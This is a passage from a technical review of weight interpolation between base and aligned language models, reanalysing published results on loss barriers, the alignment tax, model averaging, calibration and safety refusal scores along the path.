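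Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. They need a finer grid of λ values because even a small change in the routing weights can send a token to a different expert, which may make the loss on that token jump. A base model and its aligned version share the same ordering of experts, which removes one cause of barriers. Li and Shen list these models among the architectures to which recent work has extended linear mode connectivity.

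None of these experiments measures loss along the path between a base model and its preference-trained version, or across a long run of reinforcement learning like those that produce reasoning models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* sweeps paths from base to instruct models, but it measures benchmark scores rather than loss. Preference training is often short, and the continual-pretraining result suggests that even longer training can leave models connected.

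It is harder to predict whether long reinforcement learning will create a barrier. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) found a 2.86-point error barrier when a small image classifier was trained with Adam at a high learning rate. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training cut the barrier to 0.23 points. Those networks started from random weights, so the numbers do not carry over to alignment training, but they suggest that optimiser settings alone can affect the barrier between two models trained on the same data. Researchers should therefore measure the barrier for each pair of models they use.

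### Which loss to measure

A path can be flat on one kind of text and not on another, so the barrier needs measuring on at least three:

| Text | What a hump would indicate | Likely trend from base to aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out web text | General damage to language modelling | Rising, since alignment training moves the model away from such text |
| Held-out replies to instructions | Loss of the assistant's behaviour partway along | Falling |
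| Correct answers to benchmark questions | Damage to a specific skill or to the answer format | Depends on the task |

In one of their T5 experiments, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on MNLI and another on ANLI, two datasets that pose the same kind of question about different material. Along the path from the first copy to the second, accuracy on MNLI fell almost steadily while accuracy on ANLI rose. Neither dataset showed a valley, but someone who tested only one of them would have mistaken its trend for a general loss or gain in ability.

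For instruction data and benchmark answers, the loss should cover only the reply tokens. Otherwise it mostly measures how well the model predicts the question. All the models need the same text in the same prompt format, for the reasons given in the last section. Computing a loss doesn't require generating text, so researchers can use a grid of 21 or more positions even if they run the benchmarks at only 11. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* that the spacing of the grid determines which features of the loss a researcher can see.

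Frankle and colleagues' 2% limit applies to classification errors, so a language-model loss needs its own threshold. On WikiText, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has a loss about 0.23 higher than the 1-billion-parameter one. A barrier of 0.02 is less than a tenth of that difference and raises perplexity by about 2%, so it is a reasonable upper limit for treating a path as intact. The barrier can also be compared with the one on the random-direction control.

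If a barrier appears, the first thing to check is the configuration, especially embeddings or output layers that the merging tool left out. Adilova and colleagues' method can then help locate the cause. They replace one layer at a time, or a growing group of layers, with the average of the two models' weights and see when the loss rises. In an image classifier, they found that the middle layers caused the barrier, not the first or last ones.

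A curved path may avoid the barrier altogether. Where adapter tuning had left T5 copies unconnected, Qin and colleagues trained a third set of weights, θ_mid, to bend the path around the high-loss region:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)²θ_start + 2λ(1 − λ)θ_mid + λ²θ_end

This removed the performance drop. But they chose θ_mid to keep the task loss low, so flat performance on that task would not be independent evidence that capability stays constant. The new weights could also add skills that neither endpoint has.

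### The safety basin

Alignment may have a flat region of its own. Peng and colleagues, in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), describe a "safety basin", a region around an aligned model in which random changes to the weights leave it safe. *AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition. Let S be the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, and let d₁ and d₂ be two random directions of length 1. The safety of a nearby model is:

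f(α, β) = S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂)

The basin is the set of steps (α, β), within fixed limits, for which f stays at or below a chosen threshold.

The first measurements judged safety by searching replies for certain keywords. Peng and colleagues found a similar shape when a separate model, LLaMAGuard 2, judged the replies, and again on a second set of harmful requests, so the basin is unlikely to be an artefact of keyword matching. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the basin's size in Qwen2.5-7B by adding random noise to every weight. With noise of standard deviation 0.003, the model's average safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, stayed at 0.9 or above.

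If the aligned end of a path lies in such a basin, safety may barely change between λ = 1 and, say, λ = 0.8, then fall over a short stretch. Evenly spaced values of λ would then give several models that are almost equally safe and few with intermediate safety. This is another reason to choose models for an expensive experiment by their measured alignment. But the basin's width in random directions does not predict its width along the alignment vector, because that vector comes from training the model to behave differently.

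### What a low barrier leaves open

B_line is zero on any path where the loss changes at a constant rate, however large the total change. If the loss on mathematics answers climbs evenly from 1.0 to 2.0, the path has no barrier, but the model has become much worse at mathematics. Adilova and colleagues similarly warn that when the endpoints differ greatly in performance, or both perform badly, a path without a barrier does not guarantee a good model between them. Any report of results should therefore include the endpoint difference L(1) − L(0) alongside the barrier.

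Even a small change in loss can hide a large change in ability. Li and Shen tested some of their interpolated models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday physics (PIQA) and science (SciQ and ARC-Easy). Their figures allow a comparison with a smaller Pythia model:

| Model | WikiText perplexity | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia-1B | 17.7 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
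| Original Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 66.4% | 81.5% | 51.9% |
| Interpolated Pythia-1B, after matching | At most 22.3 | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |

Judged by perplexity, the interpolated model is at least as good as Pythia-410M. Its accuracy is 10 to 17 points lower.

This is partly because Li and Shen used WikiText to choose how to match the weights, so the loss on WikiText makes the interpolated models look better than they are. At λ = 0.1, perplexity falls to 13.0, well below its value at either endpoint. The barrier is about 0.53 when measured from the low points near the two ends, more than twice the reported 0.23. An ordinary alignment path involves no such tuning, and its endpoints share their pretraining, so its loss should be a better guide to ability.

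A low barrier rules out a broken midpoint like that of the unmatched Pythia-1B pair, which had a perplexity of 1,760. It cannot show that capability is constant, because a steady decline produces no barrier and a model can lose accuracy while its loss on ordinary text hardly changes. Testing whether capability is constant requires capability scores at each position on the path.

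## What averaging studies found about the alignment tax

Researchers have scored many models whose weights lie between two sets of weights, though usually to find the best one to use. Lin and colleagues, whose approach others followed, measured how RLHF lowers scores on other tasks, then averaged the weights from before and after RLHF to see how much of the loss they could undo.

### Measuring the tax

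Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data is public. They instruction-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then aligned it by rejection-sampling fine-tuning on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best reply to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on those replies.

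| Ability | Tests | Score | Trend as reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, RACE, PIQA | Accuracy; scoring method not stated | Rose, then fell |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, DROP | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1), from generated text | Fell |
| Translation | WMT 2014, French to English | Overlap of word sequences (BLEU), from generated text | Fell |

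The paper doesn't explain why common-sense accuracy rose before it fell. Early rounds may have made the model better at answering questions, and forgetting may later have outweighed that gain. The changes may also be partly due to chance, since the plotted accuracies all lie within about two percentage points of each other. A cleaner answer format could have caused the rise, but only if the researchers used generative scoring rather than likelihood scoring.

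The drops in reading and translation scores may overstate the loss of ability. F1 combines precision (the share of the reply's words that are in the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that are in the reply). If the correct answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 1, but "It is Paris" scores 0.5 because its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1. A model that learns to write fuller replies can score lower even if it still knows the answers. All the plotted reading scores for OpenLLaMA-3B are below 20 out of 100, so it probably often failed to answer in the expected form.

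### Averaging compared with other remedies

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other ways to limit forgetting:

| Method | How it works | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends RLHF sooner | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds |
| Weight penalties | Penalise distance from the starting weights | Two distance measures, five strengths each |
| LoRA | Trains only a small, low-rank addition to the weights | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
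| Distillation | Penalises differences from the starting model's predictions | Three strengths |
| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into the alignment data | 0.25 to 4 times as much text as alignment data |
| KL penalty | Lowers the reward when outputs drift from the starting model's | Three strengths |

They plotted each model's reward against its score on the other tasks and compared the Pareto fronts, which show the best score each method reaches at a given reward. Every remedy reduced the tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging had a better front than nearly all the methods that use no pretraining data. It was also much more effective than the KL penalty, which they tested with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic RLHF algorithm.

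Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost on common sense and translation. The researchers suggest that the replayed text covered too little of what the model had learned. Four times the alignment data is 1.6 billion tokens, a little over 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining. (They put the share even lower, at 0.03%.)

The comparison with early stopping matters most for experiments on weight paths. Early stopping also produces models between the two endpoints, but they lie along the training run instead of the straight line between the endpoints. Since averaging beat nearly all the alternatives, an averaged model probably keeps more capability than a partly trained one with the same reward. A flat capability score along a weight path therefore wouldn't show that training a model to the same level of alignment leaves its capability unchanged.

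They tabulate results only for two larger models that other groups trained, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The averaged versions use a separate coefficient for each group of layers, as explained below. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers the model's reply to one from GPT-4.

| Score | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
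| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34% | 66.55% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Averaging improved every score, but some gains were tiny. The 0.2-point rise in the second model's win rate equals fewer than two of the 805 prompts. The table leaves out the instruction-tuned starting models, so it doesn't show how large the tax was or whether the scores peaked partway along the path.

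Even the position of these averaged models is uncertain. The researchers recommend a coefficient of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without lowering reward. In their formula, this means λ = 0.2, so four-fifths of each weight comes from the model before RLHF. It would be surprising if a model so close to the pre-RLHF one kept the full reward. In their plots, coefficients from 0.1 to 0.6 cover roughly the upper half of the reward range, which suggests that 0.2 may be the share of the *earlier* model, in which case the recommended position would be λ = 0.8.

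### A separate coefficient for each group of layers

Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into input, middle and output blocks. When they averaged only the input block and left the others at their RLHF weights, both the reward and the reading score improved. The same happened with models trained by PPO and DPO.

This led them to heterogeneous model averaging, which Lin and colleagues first called adaptive model averaging. Each block k has its own coefficient:

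θₖ = (1 − λₖ)θₖ,before + λₖθₖ,after, with (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)/3 = λ

Fixing the mean allows a comparison with ordinary averaging at the same λ. With λ = 0.5, for example, the three coefficients might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The researchers searched for the coefficients that made about 2,000 high-reward replies from the RLHF model most probable. Using three coefficients chosen this way gave better trade-offs than using a single one. With six or nine blocks instead of three, reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, which the researchers attribute to overfitting the reward.

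This procedure fits the coefficients to alignment data, so the capability benchmarks can still serve as independent evidence. However, the researchers also searched over a setting that limits the range of the coefficients, and they don't say how they chose its value, so the capability benchmarks may have influenced that choice.

They also tried AdaMerging, an existing method that chooses coefficients to do well on a particular task. When they used it to tune all 26 layers on reading comprehension, the resulting models did poorly on common sense. So a path tuned to keep one benchmark score high can still lose other abilities.

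### The feature-diversity argument

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified model of classification. Two classifiers, a and b, each use n features of the input and share n₀ of them. Each feature fails with probability p. The averaged model uses both sets of features, which are less likely to all fail at once than either set alone.

Let ξ be the average gain in accuracy when the averaged model replaces each classifier on its own task. If the two tasks have completely different labels, ξ is zero. If they share all their labels:

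ξ = F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p)√n)

Here F is an increasing function that maps the strength of the evidence to accuracy. With no common features (n₀ = 0), the first term becomes F((1 − p)√(2n)), the accuracy of a single classifier with twice as many features. When all the features are common (n₀ = n), the two terms are equal and averaging gives no gain.

To apply this to RLHF, the researchers treat the model before RLHF as the language-task specialist and the model after it as the alignment specialist. They argue that the two tasks look most alike in the early layers, where both need good representations of words, so averaging should help most there. The experiment with the input block supports this prediction.

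The proof relies on the strong assumptions that each classifier has a single linear layer, its features are equally informative and point in unrelated directions, the noise is small, and the two tasks have the same number of labels. The theory also assumes that the two models are fitted separately, whereas an RLHF model starts from the earlier model's weights. So the two models probably share most of their features, in which case the predicted gain is close to zero.

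A more basic limitation is that the theory can't explain the trade-off in the actual results, where a higher reward came with worse reading and translation, because in both of its cases the averaged classifier does at least as well on each task as the specialist. At best, the theory explains why averaging might help in some layers.

### Mixtures that include a safety expert

Averaging can also combine models trained for different purposes. Lin and colleagues note that Ramé and colleagues had already merged models trained on different rewards but had not investigated the alignment tax. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) gives scores that can be used to follow several abilities along a path.

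They work with Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they take eight fine-tuned versions, called experts: two each for instruction following, mathematics and coding, and one each for translation and safety. A mixture is a weighted average of the experts, with weights that add up to one. They look for the mixture with the highest mean of five scores, all from generated text. The score on HarmBench, the safety test, is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses.

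Any two experts define a weight path, and the researchers tested the midpoint of every one. The best midpoint for Gemma lies between two instruction-tuned models, one from a public research collection and the other Google's official release:

| Test | Research model | Midpoint | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 65.4 | 72.3 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 66.2 | 69.8 | 66.7 |
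| MBPP (coding) | 54.2 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| FLORES+ (translation) | 52.3 | 56.5 | 44.5 |
| HarmBench refusals | 12.2 | 69.7 | 72.5 |

All four capability scores peak at the midpoint. Picking the best of 36 models tends to select scores raised by chance, but the midpoint also beat both endpoints on four other capability benchmarks that were not used to choose it. The official model refuses six times as many harmful requests as the research model, yet their mathematics scores differ by only half a point. Someone who tested only the endpoints would have concluded that mathematical capability was constant and missed a rise of about three points between them.

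The published Llama scores cover four positions on a path from the official instruct model (λ = 0) to the safety expert (λ = 1). The last row is the mean of the first four.

| Test | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 44.4 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 7.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.3 | 46.9 |
| MBPP | 58.6 | 57.0 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| FLORES+ | 22.6 | 32.5 | 49.7 | 47.8 |
| HarmBench refusals | 71.6 | 81.2 | 77.8 | 54.7 |
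| Mean capability | 50.6 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 36.7 |

(In both tables, the midpoint scores come from different hardware, which changed scores by less than a point when the researchers retested other mixtures.)

Mathematics, coding and instruction-following scores decline all along this path. Refusals peak partway, and the safety expert refuses less than the official instruct model. The translation score more than doubles by the midpoint, but translation ability probably did not improve. The test used plain prompts without a chat template, and the untuned base model scored 48.9 on it, so the official instruct model's 22.6 more likely reflects a poor response to the prompt format.

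Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, mean capability stayed within two points of its starting value while refusals rose. With an equivalence margin of two points, mean capability was constant. But mathematics fell by 7.6 points and instruction following by 8, and a 27-point rise in translation offset these losses in the mean. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues set a margin or tested for constancy, because they were looking for good trade-offs. A model developer can reasonably accept worse mathematics in exchange for better translation, but a test of constancy has to check each ability separately.

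### Does the best mixture keep the safety expert?

For Gemma, Jeong and colleagues' search method gives the safety expert 26% of the weight and divides the rest between the two instruction-tuned models. The best midpoint excludes the safety expert. On the benchmarks used for the search, the mixture with the safety expert refuses 84.1% of harmful requests, against 69.7% for the midpoint, but scores 2.2 points lower on capability on average. The mixture has the higher total score if refusals count for more than about 13% of it. On the held-out benchmarks, the threshold is about 38%.

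The study weights refusals at 20%, so the mixture with the safety expert wins on the first set of benchmarks and loses on the second. The ranking can also change with the test questions. Among the models tested directly, a mixture of the official model and the safety expert came within 0.15 points of the best midpoint. When the researchers resampled the questions 1,000 times, the winner changed in 40.9% of the samples.

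### Filling in the path from three models

To save on testing, Jeong and colleagues fit a quadratic curve through the scores at the two ends and the midpoint of a path:

Ĉ(λ) = (1 − λ)(1 − 2λ)C(0) + 4λ(1 − λ)C(½) + λ(2λ − 1)C(1)

They checked its predictions of the mean of the five scores at one-third and two-thirds of the way along 28 paths for each model. The average error was 1.74 points for Gemma, with a maximum of 8.08, and 1.38 points for Llama, with a maximum of 4.28.

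Individual abilities were harder to predict than the mean. At λ = 0.3 on the Llama path above, the predicted mean was 1.4 points too high, but the predicted translation score was 10.1 points too high because most of the rise came between 0.3 and 0.5. Three models can be enough to estimate roughly how an average changes, but they aren't enough to show that each ability stays constant.

### Going past the end of the path

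Jeong and colleagues also took the mixture their search had chosen for each model and multiplied its difference from the base model by a factor s. Setting s = 1 gives the chosen mixture, and larger values extrapolate beyond it.

| s | Gemma GSM8K | Gemma MBPP | Gemma refusals | Llama GSM8K | Llama MBPP | Llama refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.6 | 59.0 | 84.1 | 74.5 | 57.2 | 81.2 |
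| 1.5 | 65.0 | 57.0 | 91.9 | 79.2 | 55.4 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 53.6 | 94.7 | 77.1 | 0.4 | 73.4 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 49.4 | 98.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 81.6 |

For Gemma, refusals rise as capability falls. Llama behaves less regularly. At s = 2 it can still do mathematics, but its coding score is almost zero. At s = 3 it has lost nearly all its measured ability in both, yet it refuses as many harmful requests as at s = 1. A researcher who looked only at refusals might mistake this broken model for a well-aligned one.

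Even Gemma declines on only some benchmarks. From s = 1 to s = 1.5, its GSM8K score falls by 6.6 points, but its score on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, rises from 41.6 to 43.0. On coding tests, it loses 2 points on MBPP and gains 5.5 on HumanEval.

Answer format could explain part of the difference in mathematics. The GSM8K grader accepts answers only in a fixed form, and one of the Gemma mathematics experts scored 5.8% because the grader couldn't extract its answers. The same expert scored 40.2% on MATH-500, compared with 33.2% for the base model.

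## One full sweep read measure by measure

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, which Hu, Minixhofer and Collier first posted in October 2025, follows the path from base to instruct model in steps of 0.1. It covers seven models: Gemma-3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. Hu and colleagues were looking for good mixtures, as Lin and colleagues were, but they published the scores at each position, so anyone can use the data to check whether capability stayed constant.

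They followed the settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The ranking uses test software from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations* lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH as multiple-choice tests, which the software grades by likelihood scoring, and MATH and IFEval as generative tests. The MATH score covers only the hardest problems, Level 5.

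These are the scores for Gemma-3-12B, in per cent, with SLERP as the mixing rule:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH | MATH Level 5 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 35.7 | 57.8 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 35.3 | 61.1 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 62.7 | 46.8 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 33.6 | 62.9 | 52.9 | 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 33.1 | 62.5 | 55.1 | 76.2 |
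| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 33.6 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 |
| Largest change from base | −2.5 | −1.6 | +9.0 | +39.5 | +57.7 |

### Is capability constant?

With an equivalence margin of two points and the base model as the reference, GPQA is constant along the whole path. MMLU-Pro is constant up to λ = 0.9 but not at the instruct model. The other three benchmarks change by far more than two points. Averaging all five would show a rise from 33.4 to 53.9 and obscure the drop in two of the scores.

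The reference point matters as much as the margin. If the instruct model is the reference instead of the base model, MMLU-Pro is within two points only at λ = 0.9. The result reverses because the curve rises by 1.9 points and then falls by 4.4, which puts the base model near the middle of the range and the instruct model at the bottom.

The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it appears because the base model scores less than ten points above chance, which leaves little room for its score to fall. Sampling error alone could also account for most of the variation.

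BBH is the most informative column. Gemma-3-4B's score rises from 40.6% to 50.0%. BBH is scored by likelihood, so the model writes nothing, and neither refusal nor a failure to extract the answer from a rambling reply can explain the rise. Instruction tuning may have taught Gemma some reasoning, or made it better at using the three worked examples in the prompt. Llama's score also rises, from 46.5% to 50.7%, but Qwen2.5-7B has almost the same score at both ends (53.7%), with a peak of 55.5% in between. So likelihood scoring does not guarantee a flat curve, and a result for one model family doesn't carry over to another.

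The rises in MATH and IFEval are much larger, and both scores depend on generated text. The rises probably combine new skill with a change in how the model answers, but we can't tell from these data how much each contributes.

The choice of mixing rule hardly affects these results, except on IFEval. At λ = 0.4, the MMLU-Pro score is 44.3% with SLERP, 44.2% with linear mixing and 43.8% with DARE-TIES. Across the three rules, MATH scores vary by 1.3 points and IFEval scores by 8.3 points.

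### The peak between the endpoints

Hu and colleagues emphasise that some mixtures are more accurate than both of their parents. On MMLU-Pro, all seven models have at least one such mixture. The evidence is weakest for Llama, whose best SLERP mixture only ties the instruct model and whose best DARE-TIES mixture beats it by less than 0.2 points.

| Model | Base | Best SLERP or linear mixture | Instruct |
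|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 30.7 (λ = 0.4) | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 44.3 (λ = 0.4) | 39.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 51.9 (λ = 0.5) | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 29.4 (λ = 0.8) | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 37.8 (λ = 0.9) | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 45.8 (λ = 0.7) | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 37.7 (λ = 0.9) | 37.7 |

The two ends of the Qwen2.5-3B path differ in accuracy by less than a point, yet accuracy rises by 5.7 points between them. A peak like this is useful to someone who wants a better model, but it means capability does not stay constant along the path.

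The paper also reports that the gain over both parents grows with scale. This holds for Gemma, where the gain over the better parent is 0.9 points at 4 billion parameters, 1.9 at 12 billion and 2.5 at 27 billion. For Qwen, the gains are 0.6, 5.1 and 2.3 from the smallest model to the largest, so the largest model doesn't have the largest gain. If the Gemma trend continued, constancy on MMLU-Pro would be harder to achieve in larger models.

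Hu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the shape of the loss. They propose that instruction tuning drives a model into a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, and that mixing moves it back towards the base model's broader minimum. Models in broader minima often generalise better. Hu and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and cite earlier work on linear mode connectivity for the claim that the two models are connected.

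### Confidence changes more than accuracy

A model's accuracy can stay constant while its confidence changes. Calibration is the match between the two. If a model is well calibrated, it gets about 70% of the answers right among those to which it assigns a probability of 70%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

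ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 0.15. It is 50% confident on the other 40 and gets 18 right, which is 45%, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The table gives MMLU-Pro accuracy, with ECE in brackets, for three models under SLERP:

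| λ | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% (0.024) | 43.6% (0.063) | 32.7% (0.059) |
| 0.5 | 44.1% (0.265) | 45.5% (0.148) | 36.5% (0.049) |
| 0.9 | 41.4% (0.430) | 45.0% (0.277) | 37.7% (0.064) |
| 1 | 39.8% (0.533) | 43.1% (0.451) | 37.7% (0.191) |

Qwen's accuracy differs by half a point between the two ends, but its ECE is seven times as high at the instruct end. Gemma's ECE is more than twenty times as high there. If the Gemma instruct model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence is its accuracy (40%) plus its ECE, or about 93%.

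Whether a change in ECE counts as a change in capability depends on the purpose of the experiment. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can lower ECE without changing the top-ranked answer, and so without changing accuracy. But the size of a training update depends on the probabilities a model assigns, so two models with equal accuracy and very different confidence might respond differently to harmful fine-tuning. A researcher who plans a harmful fine-tuning experiment should report ECE as a separate measure.

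### Beyond the instruct model

Hu and colleagues also extrapolated past the instruct version of Gemma-3-12B by adding more than one full copy of the vector to the base model:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH | MATH Level 5 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 |
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 | 55.1 | 75.4 |
| 1.2 | 36.7 | 32.3 | 61.7 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| 1.5 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 57.2 | 33.9 | 58.8 |
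| 1.8 | 17.8 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 2.4 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 24.7 | 31.7 | 0.6 | 10.4 |

With a two-point margin around the instruct model's scores, all five scores count as constant at λ = 1.1, but three fail at 1.2, so this path leaves very little room for extrapolation. By λ = 2, MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores are close to chance (about 10% and 25%). The ECE on MMLU-Pro has reached 0.67, so the model's average confidence is almost 80% even though its accuracy is near chance.

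Benchmark scores fall at different rates. Between λ = 1 and 1.5, MATH falls by 22 points and GPQA by only 4, so a study that used GPQA alone would have missed most of the loss. IFEval also falls, so moving further along the vector doesn't make this model a better assistant either.

### A jump in the last tenth of the path

Several scores change abruptly between λ = 0.9 and the released instruct model. Llama's IFEval score jumps, while its MMLU-Pro accuracy does not change. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH score rises from 35.8% to 49.0%, after gaining only 13 points over the whole path up to λ = 0.9. Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU-Pro score drops by five points.

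A real threshold close to the instruct model could cause this. But the Gemma extrapolations continue the path beyond λ = 1, and they make it possible to see whether the change continues too. These are the increases in ECE for Gemma-3-12B over three successive steps:

| Test | From 0.8 to 0.9 | From 0.9 to 1 | From 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| GPQA | 0.048 | 0.126 | 0.025 |
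| BBH | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.014 |

On all three tests, the middle step is at least twice as large as the one before it and more than four times as large as the one after. Confidence can't exceed 100%, which may explain the small last step but doesn't explain the large middle one. Something other than λ seems to have changed between the mixtures and the released model.

One possible cause is the chat template. Hugging Face's leaderboard data has a true-or-false "Chat Template" field for each model, so the setting can differ between models. If Hu and colleagues applied the template to the instruct models but not to the mixtures, the last step would change both the weights and the prompt. However, Gemma's accuracy and IFEval scores change smoothly through λ = 1, and a new prompt format would probably have disturbed them. The merging tool may instead have left some weights, such as those in the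 output layer, at their base values. This could change the model's confidence more than its choice of answers.

Both explanations are conjecture. The appendix on the evaluation setup gives the number of worked examples and the numerical precision, but not each model's template or tokenizer. The configuration test described earlier would settle the matter if applied at λ = 1.

The answer affects the claim that mixtures beat both parents. For Gemma-3-12B the claim looks safe, because MMLU-Pro accuracy declines gradually from λ = 0.4 to 1 and beyond. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy is still rising at λ = 0.9, and the comparison with the instruct model depends entirely on the suspicious last step.

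### Scores that swing while the weights barely move

The second anomaly is in the IFEval scores of Qwen2.5-7B. Linear mixing and SLERP should produce nearly the same models here, and MMLU-Pro shows no sign of trouble:

| λ | IFEval, SLERP | IFEval, linear | MMLU-Pro, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 31.1 | 44.0 |
| 0.2 | 35.5 | **23.1** | 44.8 |
| 0.3 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 45.0 |
| 0.4 | 44.9 | **27.0** | 45.2 |
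| 0.5 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 45.5 |
| 0.6 | 53.4 | **32.7** | 45.6 |
| 0.7 | 55.8 | **34.0** | 45.8 |
| 0.8 | 58.0 | **36.4** | 45.7 |
| 0.9 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 45.2 |

Four of the linear scores are within three points of the SLERP curve. The other five, in bold, are all between 60% and 65% of the SLERP score at the same position. Random noise would scatter the scores, and a loss barrier would show up in the neighbouring models and in MMLU-Pro. The scores instead fall on two separate curves, which suggests two different test configurations.

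Qwen2.5-1.5B provides stronger evidence. At λ = 0.5, SLERP and linear mixing give weights that point in exactly the same direction and, if the two models being mixed are nearly parallel, have almost the same length. The two midpoint models have identical accuracy and ECE on all three multiple-choice tests, to the last published digit. Their MATH scores are 10.6% and 10.7%, but on IFEval one scores 24.8% and the other 20.0%. They are very probably the same model tested twice, so the IFEval difference of almost five points must come from the test rather than the weights.

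Whatever the cause, it affects IFEval but not the multiple-choice tests. This makes a chat template applied to every benchmark a less likely explanation, because it would have changed the multiple-choice scores too. A problem with the token that ends a reply would better explain the pattern, though for the Qwen mixtures this remains a guess. IFEval gives the model no worked examples, so nothing in the prompt shows where the reply should stop, and a reply that runs on may break a word limit or a required ending. Multiple-choice tests generate no text, and the MATH prompt has four worked examples to imitate. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face's account of its redesigned ranking, describes a similar fault in the earlier GSM8K test, which used a colon to end generation and so unfairly lowered the scores of many verbose models.

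Most of the IFEval scores for Llama's DARE-TIES mixtures don't correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 541 prompts. At λ = 0.1, for example, the score of 28.81% would mean 155.9 prompts. All the other IFEval scores in the published table do correspond to whole numbers, so the anomalous ones may come from a different metric, and comparing them with the SLERP scores is unsafe.

The general upward trend in IFEval is still believable because it appears in every model family. But a difference of 10 or even 20 points between two neighbouring mixtures is weak evidence about their weights.

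### Did alignment change?

The claim under test also requires alignment to change by a useful amount. Hu and colleagues tested two of the models on ToxiGen, which they describe as a measure of generated toxicity, and on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. A higher score is safer on ToxiGen, and a lower score is safer on WMDP.

| λ | Gemma-3-12B ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B WMDP |
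|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
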